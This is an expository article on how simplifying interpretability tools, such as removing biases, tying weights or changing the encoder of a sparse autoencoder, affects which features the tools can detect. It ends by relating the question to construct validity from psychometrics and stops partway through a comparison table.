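# Whether simplifying an interpretability tool changes what it measures

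## Interpretability tools and the parts that get simplified

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers often run text or images through the network, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train a second, much smaller model on those numbers to pick out properties such as the language of a sentence. They often simplify this smaller model, which is their measurement tool, by deleting a term from its equation or forcing two sets of weights to be equal. This makes the tool easier to read or train, but it may also change what the tool measures.

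Suppose one layer of a network produces two numbers for each sentence, near (3, 3) for French and near (1, 1) for English. One tool adds the two numbers and subtracts 4. It gives about 2 for French and −2 for English, so the sign separates the languages. A second tool can only multiply each number by a weight and add the results, without subtracting a constant. The French pair is three times the English pair, so the totals for the two languages have the same sign whatever weights training finds. A researcher using the first tool would conclude that the layer distinguishes French from English, but a researcher using the second tool on the same network would not.

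### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation, x. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations each contain 512 numbers.

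A feature is a property that the network is supposed to represent in its activations, whether or not any tool finds it. The definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) loosely define features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (a single position in the list), and they concede that this is slightly circular. They reject counting any function of the input as a feature, because that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also reject counting only properties that people understand, because that would exclude structure that a network uses but nobody has yet recognised.

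Most tools also rely on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the direction vectors of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

A tool can read each feature in a layer without interference from the others if every feature has a direction at right angles to the rest. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that, in a toy model, this is possible only while the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions. Packing in more features than dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important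 and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to a reading taken along its neighbour's direction, even when the neighbouring feature is absent. This is tolerable when features are sparse, because two of them seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out small false readings. Superposition may also explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

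### Linear probes

Researchers usually use a linear probe when they can name the feature in advance. They collect activations, label each one (for example, French or not French), and train a weight vector w and an intercept c so that w·x + c is positive for one label and negative for the other, where x is the activation. The first tool in the opening case is a probe with w = (1, 1) and c = −4, and the second is a probe with no c.

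The same weighted sum can predict a quantity instead of a label. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) applied it to networks trained to solve physics equations. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, which describes a simple fluid with shock waves, the probe accounted for 66% of the variance in the equation's diffusion term. They also ran the probe on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and it accounted for less than 8% of the variance in 95% of them. This comparison matters because any network of the same shape computes many smooth functions of its input, and a probe may succeed on those whatever the network has learned.

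A probe can detect only what its labels describe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) draw on this limit in *Position* to argue that simple classifiers do well at detecting a concept the researcher has already specified, while sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. The form that Bricken and colleagues used has become the standard starting point:

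z = g(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder, which subtracts a learned vector b, the centring bias, from the activation. Each row of the matrix W_enc then turns the result into one number for one latent, which is a single unit of the tool. The encoder bias b_enc adds a learned constant to each number, and the function g sets most of them to zero. The resulting list, z, holds the latents' readings, and a latent fires when its reading is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's column of W_dec by that latent's reading, sums the results and adds b back to get the rebuilt activation x_hat.

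This example uses an activation with two numbers, x = (4, 1.5), and an SAE with three latents. The vector b is (1, 1). The rows of W_enc are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), the columns of W_dec are the same three vectors, and every entry of b_enc is −0.5. The function g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- Subtracting b from x gives (3, 0.5).
- The three encoder rows turn this into 3, 0.5 and −2.2.
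- Adding the encoder bias gives 2.5, 0 and −2.7, and ReLU leaves z = (2.5, 0, 0).
- The decoder computes 2.5 × (1, 0) + (1, 1), so x_hat = (3.5, 1).

One of the three latents has fired. The reconstructed activation differs from the original by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the total squared error is 0.5.

ReLU alone does not guarantee sparsity. With the encoder bias at zero, the same SAE would read (3, 0.5, 0) and rebuild x exactly, but with two latents firing. Adding an L1 penalty to the squared error pushes training towards the sparser answer. The penalty is the sum of the readings' absolute values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 for the sparse answer and 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 for the exact one. The penalty also lowers the readings of latents that do fire. The first latent reads 2.5, although the centred activation extends 3 along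 its direction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage" in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

TopK achieves sparsity without the penalty by keeping the k largest numbers and setting all others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), partly because it lets researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Their version has no encoder bias. In the example, TopK with k = 1 and no encoder bias produces (3, 0, 0) and rebuilds (4, 1), which cuts the squared error to 0.25. Some designs use both functions. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, applies ReLU and then TopK.

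### Three simplifications

Removing biases means fixing b, b_enc or both at zero, or dropping c in a linear probe. Tying weights means making W_enc the transpose of W_dec, so that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column. A norm constraint fixes or limits the length of a weight vector, usually by holding every column of W_dec at length 1.

The worked example keeps both biases but follows the other two rules, since its encoder rows equal its decoder columns and each has length 1. An untied SAE could compute the first latent from the activation's dot product with (1, −0.2) and still add a multiple of (1, 0) to the reconstructed activation.

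Published SAEs combine these choices in different ways. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to estimate how many features a layer holds. Its choices are nearly the same as those Cunningham and colleagues made two years earlier, while other groups kept more of the full equation.

| SAE | Centring bias | Encoder bias | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
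| Cunningham and colleagues | none | yes | tied |
| Bricken and colleagues | yes | yes | separate |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK version | yes | none | equal at the start of training, then separate |
| Bereska and colleagues | none | yes | tied |
| Patil and colleagues | added to the output only | yes | equal at the start of training, then separate |

### Why researchers simplify

The most obvious reason to simplify is to make the SAE smaller, though this applies mainly to tying. The encoder and decoder each hold one weight for every pairing of a latent with an activation coordinate, while the biases hold one number per latent and one per coordinate. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE for activations of 10,000 numbers, with 100 times as many latents, would have about 20 billion parameters. Tying would remove half of them. Deleting both biases would remove only about one million, so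 people who drop biases must have other motives. A milder kind of sharing can also save weights. The encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues has two paths, one to decide which latents fire and one to set their strength. Separate weights for each path would have made the SAE 50% larger, so they let the paths share directions, which added two numbers per latent.

Researchers also tie weights to get one direction per feature. An untied latent has two vectors, one that detects the feature and one that rebuilds it, so a researcher who wants a single direction has to choose between them. Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying their weights in 2023. They expected the vector that detects a feature and the vector that defines it to be "the same or highly similar"; tying halves the memory that the SAE needs; and it removes doubt about which vector to interpret. A comment under *Comparing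 Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of the same team, adds that tying makes it easier to follow what happens when a researcher deletes a feature. If a latent's direction has length 1 and its reading is 5, subtracting 5 times that direction from the activation brings the reading to zero, and the SAE's reconstruction loses exactly the vector that the researcher subtracted. Researchers still disagree about whether the two directions should coincide.

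Some researchers want to read a tool's weights without running any data through it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents from weights alone and test those interpretations by removing latents. Weights are easier to interpret this way when they have a visible structure. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) goes further than weight tying and drops the decoder, on the grounds that an ordinary SAE's encoder weights show only faint patterns, while an encoder that must carry the whole representation learns weights that people can read as prototypes.

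Norm constraints fix the length of the decoder columns, which stops training from lowering the L1 penalty without making anything sparser. In the worked example, doubling the first decoder column to (2, 0) and halving the latent's reading to 1.25 leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged but lowers the L1 penalty from 2.5 to 1.25. Without the constraint, training could repeat this rescaling indefinitely. Fixing the length also gives readings a common unit, although *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a reading of 1 in two different SAEs does not necessarily represent an equal change to the network.

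The stated reasons for simplifying the biases are modest. Patil and colleagues rescale every coordinate to a mean of zero before passing it to the SAE, so they consider a learned centring step redundant. Bereska and colleagues wanted a "transparent baseline" and accepted slightly worse performance to get it.

The remaining motive for tying weights is stability. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, tie their weights throughout training "to stabilize training" and cite Gao and colleagues as the precedent. But Gao and colleagues set the encoder equal to the decoder's transpose only at the start of training, and they did so to prevent dead latents, which never fire. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. With the matched start and an extra loss term, 7% died, even in an SAE with 16 million latents.

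*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) examined whether SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn the same latents. On images of handwritten digits, using a matched start and decoder columns of length 1 raised the share of latents with a close counterpart in another run from about 4% to 48%. Under a stricter test that required both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, the share rose only from zero to 1.7%. Two runs of the same SAE can therefore learn different latents by chance, and a comparison between a full SAE and a simplified one has to account for this.

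### Simplifying the tool and simplifying the network

All of these changes affect only the tool. The network under study stays frozen, so its activations are the same whichever SAE or probe a researcher trains on them. Researchers can also try to simplify the network itself by training it to have neurons that are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on this before turning to SAEs. They trained networks with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

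They explain the result with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So training on next-word prediction favors a neuron that mixes two features. A network simplified in this way is also a different network with different activations, so findings about it may not hold for the original. By contrast, a full SAE and a simplified one can both run on the same stored activations.

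## Rewriting a tool and restricting it

Each setting of an SAE's weights and biases gives one function from activations to readings and rebuilt activations. A tool's form determines the set of functions it can compute, and training picks one of them. A simplification can shrink this set or leave it intact. Even if it leaves the set intact, it can change which function training picks.

### Three kinds of change

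A rewriting can still compute every function the old tool could. Proving that a change is a rewriting means showing that, for any setting of the old tool, some setting of the new one gives the same output for every input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for the centring bias in the encoder in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The encoder computes W_enc(x − b) + b_enc, which equals W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b). The term in brackets is constant for each latent, so the encoder bias can include it. In the earlier worked example, the first latent's bias would move from −0.5 to −1.5, and its reading for x = (4, 1.5) would stay at 2.5. Patil and colleagues therefore lose no functions by adding the centring vector only to the output.

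A restriction removes some of the functions a tool can compute, so finding one lost function is enough to prove that a change is a restriction. Dropping a probe's intercept is a restriction, because a probe without an intercept can't give opposite signs to French at (3, 3) and English at (1, 1).

The same edit can rewrite one tool and restrict another. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues has a centring bias, b, but no encoder bias that could absorb the constant if they stopped subtracting b. Without the subtraction, every latent's score for French would be exactly three times its score for English, so the latents would rank in the same order and the same ones would fire for both languages. Subtracting b = (2, 2) changes the two activations to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so different latents can fire for each.

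A change in which functions training favors is harder to spot in the algebra, because every function remains available. Initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose rules out no functions, since training can then move the two apart, but it helped Gao and colleagues keep most of their latents alive. Fixing the length of the decoder columns can have a similar effect, because an untied encoder can make up for the lost scale while the L1 penalty ranks the available functions differently. To detect such a change, a researcher has to train both versions on the same activations from several seeds and check whether the versions differ from each other by more than two runs of the same version do. A rewriting also needs this test, because gradient descent can reach different solutions from two forms that express identical functions.

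### What it takes to find a feature

Restricting a tool does harm only if finding some feature required one of the functions the restriction removes. To judge this, researchers compare a latent's receptive field, which is the set of activations on which it fires, with the set of activations in which the feature is present. Zhang and colleagues define three grades of match between these sets, for both single latents and groups of latents. A group counts as firing only when all its members fire.

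- **Detection** requires the group to fire on every activation that has the feature. It may fire on others too, so a latent that always fires detects everything.
- **Separation** also requires the group not to fire on any activation in the data that lacks the feature.
- **Approximation** applies both conditions to the whole activation space, including regions where no data lie. It tolerates violations up to a total probability ε, under a distribution that the researcher chooses.

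Suppose an activation is a single number, and a feature is present when that number is between 5 and 6 and absent when it is between 1 and 2. A latent that fires above 3 separates the two cases. But it would also fire at 100, which no input has produced, so it may approximate the feature badly. If it is paired with a latent that fires below 7, both fire only between 3 and 7, which is a much tighter fit.

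For ReLU latents, Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when separation is possible. The receptive field of a ReLU latent is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Their proof uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. One latent can separate a feature only if the hull of the activations with the feature and the hull of those without it do not touch. The condition for a group of latents is weaker, requiring only that the hull of the activations with the feature not contain or touch any activation without it. Suppose activations with the feature lie at 5–6 on a line, and those without it lie at 1–2 and 9–10. No single latent can isolate the feature, but a latent that fires above 3 and another that fires below 8 can do it together. If the activations with the feature instead form a ring around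 a cluster without it, no group can isolate the feature, because the ring's hull contains the cluster.

Approximation takes more latents as dimensions are added. For a feature that fills a smooth convex region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of a group of m latents by a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Doubling the number of latents lowers this bound by 75% in two dimensions, but by only about 9% in 16.

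All these results concern what some choice of weights could achieve. Training may never find those weights.

### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give a general way to work out receptive fields. They describe the encoder's nonlinear step as a projection, which replaces a list of numbers v with the nearest list in some allowed set S:

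Π_S(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every list without negative entries, and TopK also limits the lists to at most k positive entries. If v = (3, 0.5, −2.2), the nearest list in S is (3, 0.5, 0) for ReLU and (3, 0, 0) for TopK with k = 1. In JumpReLU, a latent is zero until its input passes a learned threshold θ, and then equals the input. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and θ times an on/off step, and the step is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

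Training an SAE then becomes an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Leaving out the centring bias, it reads:

minimise Σ ‖x − W_dec z‖² + λR(z) over W_dec and z

subject to z = the π in S that minimises ‖W_enc x + b_enc − π‖²

The upper line, with an R that penalises non-sparse readings, is sparse coding. This older method searches for the best few directions for each activation separately. The lower line allows only readings that the encoder can produce, so two SAEs with the same loss but different encoders search different sets of solutions.

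The encoder determines the shape of a latent's receptive field. A ReLU latent fires when w·x plus its bias exceeds zero, and a JumpReLU latent fires when the same sum exceeds θ, so both have half-spaces as receptive fields. A TopK latent fires when its score is among the k largest. For a given set of k latents to fire, each must score higher than every latent outside the set, and each of these comparisons defines a flat boundary. Without an encoder bias, all the boundaries pass through the centring bias, or through the origin if the SAE has none, so they enclose a hyperpyramid, an unbounded cone with flat sides. The latent's receptive field is the union of the hyperpyramids for all the sets that include it.

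This union can have gaps. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each activation is a single number x, k = 2, and three latents score 1, x + 2 and −x + 2. The first latent fires at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, where the other two score higher. A ReLU latent that fires at x = −2 and x = 2 must also fire at x = 0.

Single SAE latents can match single features only under certain conditions, which Hindupur and colleagues call the SAE's implicit assumptions about the data. ReLU and JumpReLU latents need a flat boundary between a feature and everything else. TopK latents need features to differ in angle as seen from the centre. TopK also uses the same number of latents, k, for every activation, which suits features that all span the same number of dimensions.

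SpaDE was designed to show that the reasoning also works in reverse, from properties of data to an encoder that fits them. It is meant for data in which some features can't be separated from the rest by a flat boundary, and in which features differ in how many dimensions they occupy. SpaDE gives each latent a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and measures the squared distance from the activation to each prototype. It multiplies these distances by −λ, where λ is here a learned scale, and then finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With λ = 1 and prototypes at 1 and 3, an activation of 1.2 gives readings of (1, 0), and an activation of 1.9 gives (0.7, 0.3). The number of active latents can vary, and each latent's receptive field lies around its prototype.

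| Encoder | Allowed readings | Receptive field | Condition for one latent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no negative entries | half-space | a flat boundary separates the feature |
| JumpReLU | zero, or above a threshold | half-space | a flat boundary separates the feature |
| TopK | no negative entries, at most k above zero | union of hyperpyramids | features differ in angle and have equal dimension |
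| SpaDE | no negative entries, sum of 1 | region around a prototype | features lie far enough apart |

Replacing a ReLU SAE with SpaDE adds some functions that the encoder can compute and removes others. Hindupur and colleagues show that SpaDE equals a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases change from region to region, so it can compute functions that a ReLU encoder with fixed weights and biases can't. But SpaDE's readings always sum to 1, so they are shares of a fixed total, and it can never leave all latents at zero as a ReLU encoder can.

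### Four experiments on the shape of features

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data, a small language model and a vision model. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active) with recall (the share of the feature's activations on which the latent fires). An F1 of 1 means the latent fires exactly when the feature is active.

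The first dataset had six clusters of points in a plane, each representing one feature. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner cluster, because each inner cluster lies within the triangle formed by the outer three. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE's best latents reached 1 on both.

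The half-space shape explains only part of that limit. A latent that fires on exactly three equal clusters has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. But a half-plane can contain an inner cluster and just one outer neighbour, which would give an F1 of about 0.67, so the trained latents were worse than the encoder allowed. TopK shows this more clearly. Its latents did rather poorly on both inner and outer clusters, even though the six clusters differ in angle, which should suit TopK.

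Reconstruction error did not reveal these differences. With many latents active, three of the four tools had similar errors. TopK had a lower error because it used two latents as axes for the whole plane, which reconstructs points efficiently but does not help tell clusters apart.

The second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had equal total variance but varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE used the same number of latents, k, for every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other three tools used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and kept their error below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, the number of active latents in SpaDE almost equalled each cluster's dimension.

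For the semi-synthetic test, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and treated parts of speech as the features. SpaDE's best latents again scored 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech, so no single setting was best for every part of speech. The comparison favoured the other methods over SpaDE, because the researchers reported each one's best result from a sweep of settings but ran SpaDE with the settings they had used on the synthetic data.

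The natural data came from running DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs from ten classes. Each SAE had only 200 latents. SpaDE had the highest F1 for every class and scored 1 on four of them: tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. In the other SAEs, latents commonly fired together across classes.

These results support the claim that the encoder's form affects what individual latents pick out, but they are weaker evidence that SpaDE is the better general tool. The features in all four experiments were mutually exclusive, in the way that a word cannot be both a noun and a verb in the same position, whereas SAEs are usually meant for activations in which many features are present at once. SpaDE also split one synthetic cluster in two, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialised at high sparsity.

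### The one-pass encoder as a simplification

Even the full SAE is a simplified form of sparse coding, which solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, often over many steps. An SAE replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and one nonlinear step, using the same weights for every activation. This is much faster, but the readings may be worse than the best ones possible with the same decoder, a shortfall called the amortisation gap.

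*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this form must have such a gap in settings where sparse coding can recover the features exactly. One step of the proof considers N inputs that each contain a different one of N features. The table of correct readings is diagonal and has rank N. The encoder computes its scores from activations with only M numbers, so when M is smaller than N, its table of scores has a lower rank. The linear step alone therefore cannot produce the correct readings. Training can widen the gap further. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that closing the gap takes an encoder that is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

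*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the method of computing readings matters by changing only that method and keeping the trained decoders fixed. Each synthetic activation had 768 numbers and contained about 60 of 3,072 features. With a ReLU encoder, the correlation between readings and true feature strengths was 0.833. Solving the sparse coding problem for each activation instead raised the correlation to 0.975 and the share of variance explained from 66% to 89%. With 12,000 features, the decoder had learned mostly wrong directions, so the same change raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

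Matching pursuit is a search that takes less compute and picks latents one at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Suppose the centred activation is (3, 0.5) and the decoder columns are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 scores the columns 3, 2.7 and 0.5. It selects the first two, which overlap heavily, and reconstructs the activation as (5.16, 1.62). Matching pursuit also picks the first column with a score of 3, but then subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 0.5). The third column fits this remainder best, and adding it reconstructs the activation exactly.

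Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built this procedure into an SAE and trained it on images of handwritten digits. The SAE has about half the parameters of the four one-pass SAEs they compared it with, because it has no separate encoder weights, and it rebuilt the images better at every sparsity level they tried. Using one vector to both detect and rebuild a feature restricts a one-pass SAE, but it restricts matching pursuit much less, because the repeated subtraction does what separate encoder weights would otherwise do.

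*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, tests whether the change uncovers features that one-pass SAEs distort. Its synthetic data contain 11 general features, three of which have three specific features each. General and specific directions are at right angles, while directions at the same level may overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature and the general latent fails to fire on those inputs. (BatchTopK limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per input.) A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct activations on their own, kept the two levels separate but distorted the relations between features at the same level. Matching pursuit recovered the structure both between and within levels when overlap was low or moderate, but was less accurate on both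 when overlap was high. On a model that handles images and captions, matching pursuit found many latents that responded to both, whereas one-pass SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each.

Later tests of matching pursuit were less favourable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic activations with 16,384 features, many of them correlated or hierarchical. Matching pursuit explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) raises the related concern that matching pursuit may learn duplicates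 of strong features to fit noise. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that on language models, matching pursuit has improved reconstruction without reducing absorption or making single latents better classifiers, and that it needs k sequential passes.

The one-pass encoder can therefore help, because this restriction prevents some ways of fitting noise. The search method matters too. Choi and colleagues also trained a tool that solves the sparse coding problem throughout training, and it recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, ahead of matching pursuit and five other SAEs. But they added a correction for shrinkage and a penalty on similar directions, so the gain does not come from the search alone. Their synthetic features were also independent of each other, unlike Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's.

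### When a feature breaks the assumption

Hindupur and colleagues' theory supports the claim that if an architecture assumes some property, no single latent will match a feature without it. The tool may still represent such a feature with several latents. The theory therefore doesn't show that the tool will miss every such feature, though they come close to saying so when they write that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

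Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight clusters in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405, while a group of seven, counted as firing only when all seven fired, reached 0.887. Each latent cut off some of the neighbours, and together they enclosed the target. These are the best results from ten seeds, so they show what a trained SAE can contain more than what one typically contains. On photographs, a group of five latents also raised the F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768. Of 15 features (ten photograph classes and five Yelp star ratings), 13 had their best ReLU score with a group. When TopK SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK latent. Changing the encoder altered how many latents were needed to detect a feature, which is a smaller effect than altering whether it could be detected at all.

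Groups that require every member to fire cannot isolate the ring described earlier. If a researcher instead counts the feature as present when any member fires, several half-planes can cover the ring and leave out its centre. This resembles feature splitting, where several specific latents divide up a general feature.

Language models offer similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, using tokens labelled by their first letters. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" did not fire on 682 tokens that begin with the letter. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of those tokens, but a researcher who looked only at the "s" latent would count them as misses.

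A TopK SAE can still lose information because it cannot use more than k directions for any one activation. When k was too small for a cluster in the 128-dimensional data, the reconstruction lacked part of the variation. Splitting a feature across latents also makes it harder to discover, even when nothing is missing. Someone who already knows the feature can search for the right group of latents, but someone using an SAE to discover features usually reads one latent at a time and may never assemble the group.

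An SAE may not identify features accurately even when the assumption holds. Every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data is a direction by construction, and linear probes identified the 4,096 most common ones with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. If a simplified SAE misses a feature, a researcher therefore needs to test the full SAE on the same activations before attributing the miss to the functions that the simplification removed.

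## Construct validity: what a tool is supposed to measure

Researchers can score an SAE exactly on synthetic data because they built the features in and know which activations contain them. They don't have this information for a real language model. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from test scores. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, such a property is called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, counts any summary of consistent behaviour as a score, including the behaviour of objects and institutions, so the readings of a probe or a latent qualify.

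### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea of construct validity for cases where no outside standard can settle whether a test is right. An employer can check a hiring test against later job performance, but if a psychologist checks an anxiety test against a psychiatrist's ratings, the ratings may be no more accurate than the test.

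"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" proposes writing down the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Together, these laws form a nomological network. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and each law that involves something observable gives a prediction to test.

In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further results favour the anxiety interpretation. The scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

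A researcher who labels a latent "French" could predict that it will fire on novels and recipes written in French, but not on Spanish text or on English sentences about Paris. Adding the latent's direction to an activation should also make the model more likely to continue in French. If a prediction fails, the cause may be unclear. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests of one construct disagree, either test may be at fault, or the construct itself may need revising. For example, "French" might need revising as a construct if the network represents French vocabulary and French grammar separately.

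Mathematical analysis of a scoring rule can also be evidence against a test. Psychologists had measured empathy by how well a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire. Analysis showed that the score depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so it could not isolate sensitivity to a particular person. The proofs about half-spaces and hyperpyramids provide the same kind of evidence about SAE encoders, because they show, before anyone collects data, which differences a single latent cannot track.

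An instrument can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to validate it. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physics explained why, so we now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Some of the labels used to train a probe may also be wrong, so when the probe disagrees with a label, the probe may be right.

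### Reliability and agreement between methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability from validity by how much the compared methods differ. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while agreement between methods that are as different as possible is evidence of validity. Most comparisons fall between these extremes.

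Training the same SAE from two seeds and comparing the latents tests reliability. Comparing a latent with a probe trained on labels, or with the effect of deleting the latent's direction, comes closer to testing validity. Jedryszek and Crook's matched start and fixed column lengths therefore improved reliability, but the latents could still have been the wrong ones. A tool can even be perfectly reliable and wrong, like the probe without an intercept in the opening example, which fails to separate French from English on every run.

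Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also ask for discriminant evidence, meaning that a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of other things. They collect both kinds in a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods, and set four requirements:

- Different measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
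- They should correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits that share a method.
- The pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whichever methods the researcher uses.

A social intelligence test from the 1930s failed badly as a measure of a distinct trait, because three of its subtests correlated no more strongly with each other than with three subtests of general mental alertness. The correlations among the social intelligence subtests were 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, while their correlations with the mental alertness subtests ranged from 0.29 to 0.48.

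A measurement method can also produce correlations by itself. In an early study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of the same drive. Hunger scores from the wheel and from a different apparatus correlated at only 0.48, evidently because much of the wheel score reflected the apparatus rather than the drive.

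An SAE's form can have the same effect. Because SpaDE's readings must sum to 1, a negative correlation between two of its latents may come from this rule rather than from the features. To find out, a researcher would have to measure the same features with a tool that lacks the rule.

### Rival accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl's account is based on how a score relates to other things. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler test. A measure is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score, and they consider the attribute's relations to other attributes irrelevant.

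Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another. He also considers it an open question whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings, which psychometricians study as measurement invariance.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three accounts for benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to rate language models. The table applies each account to the "French" latent.

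| Account | What makes a measurement valid | What a researcher would need to show |
|---|---|---|
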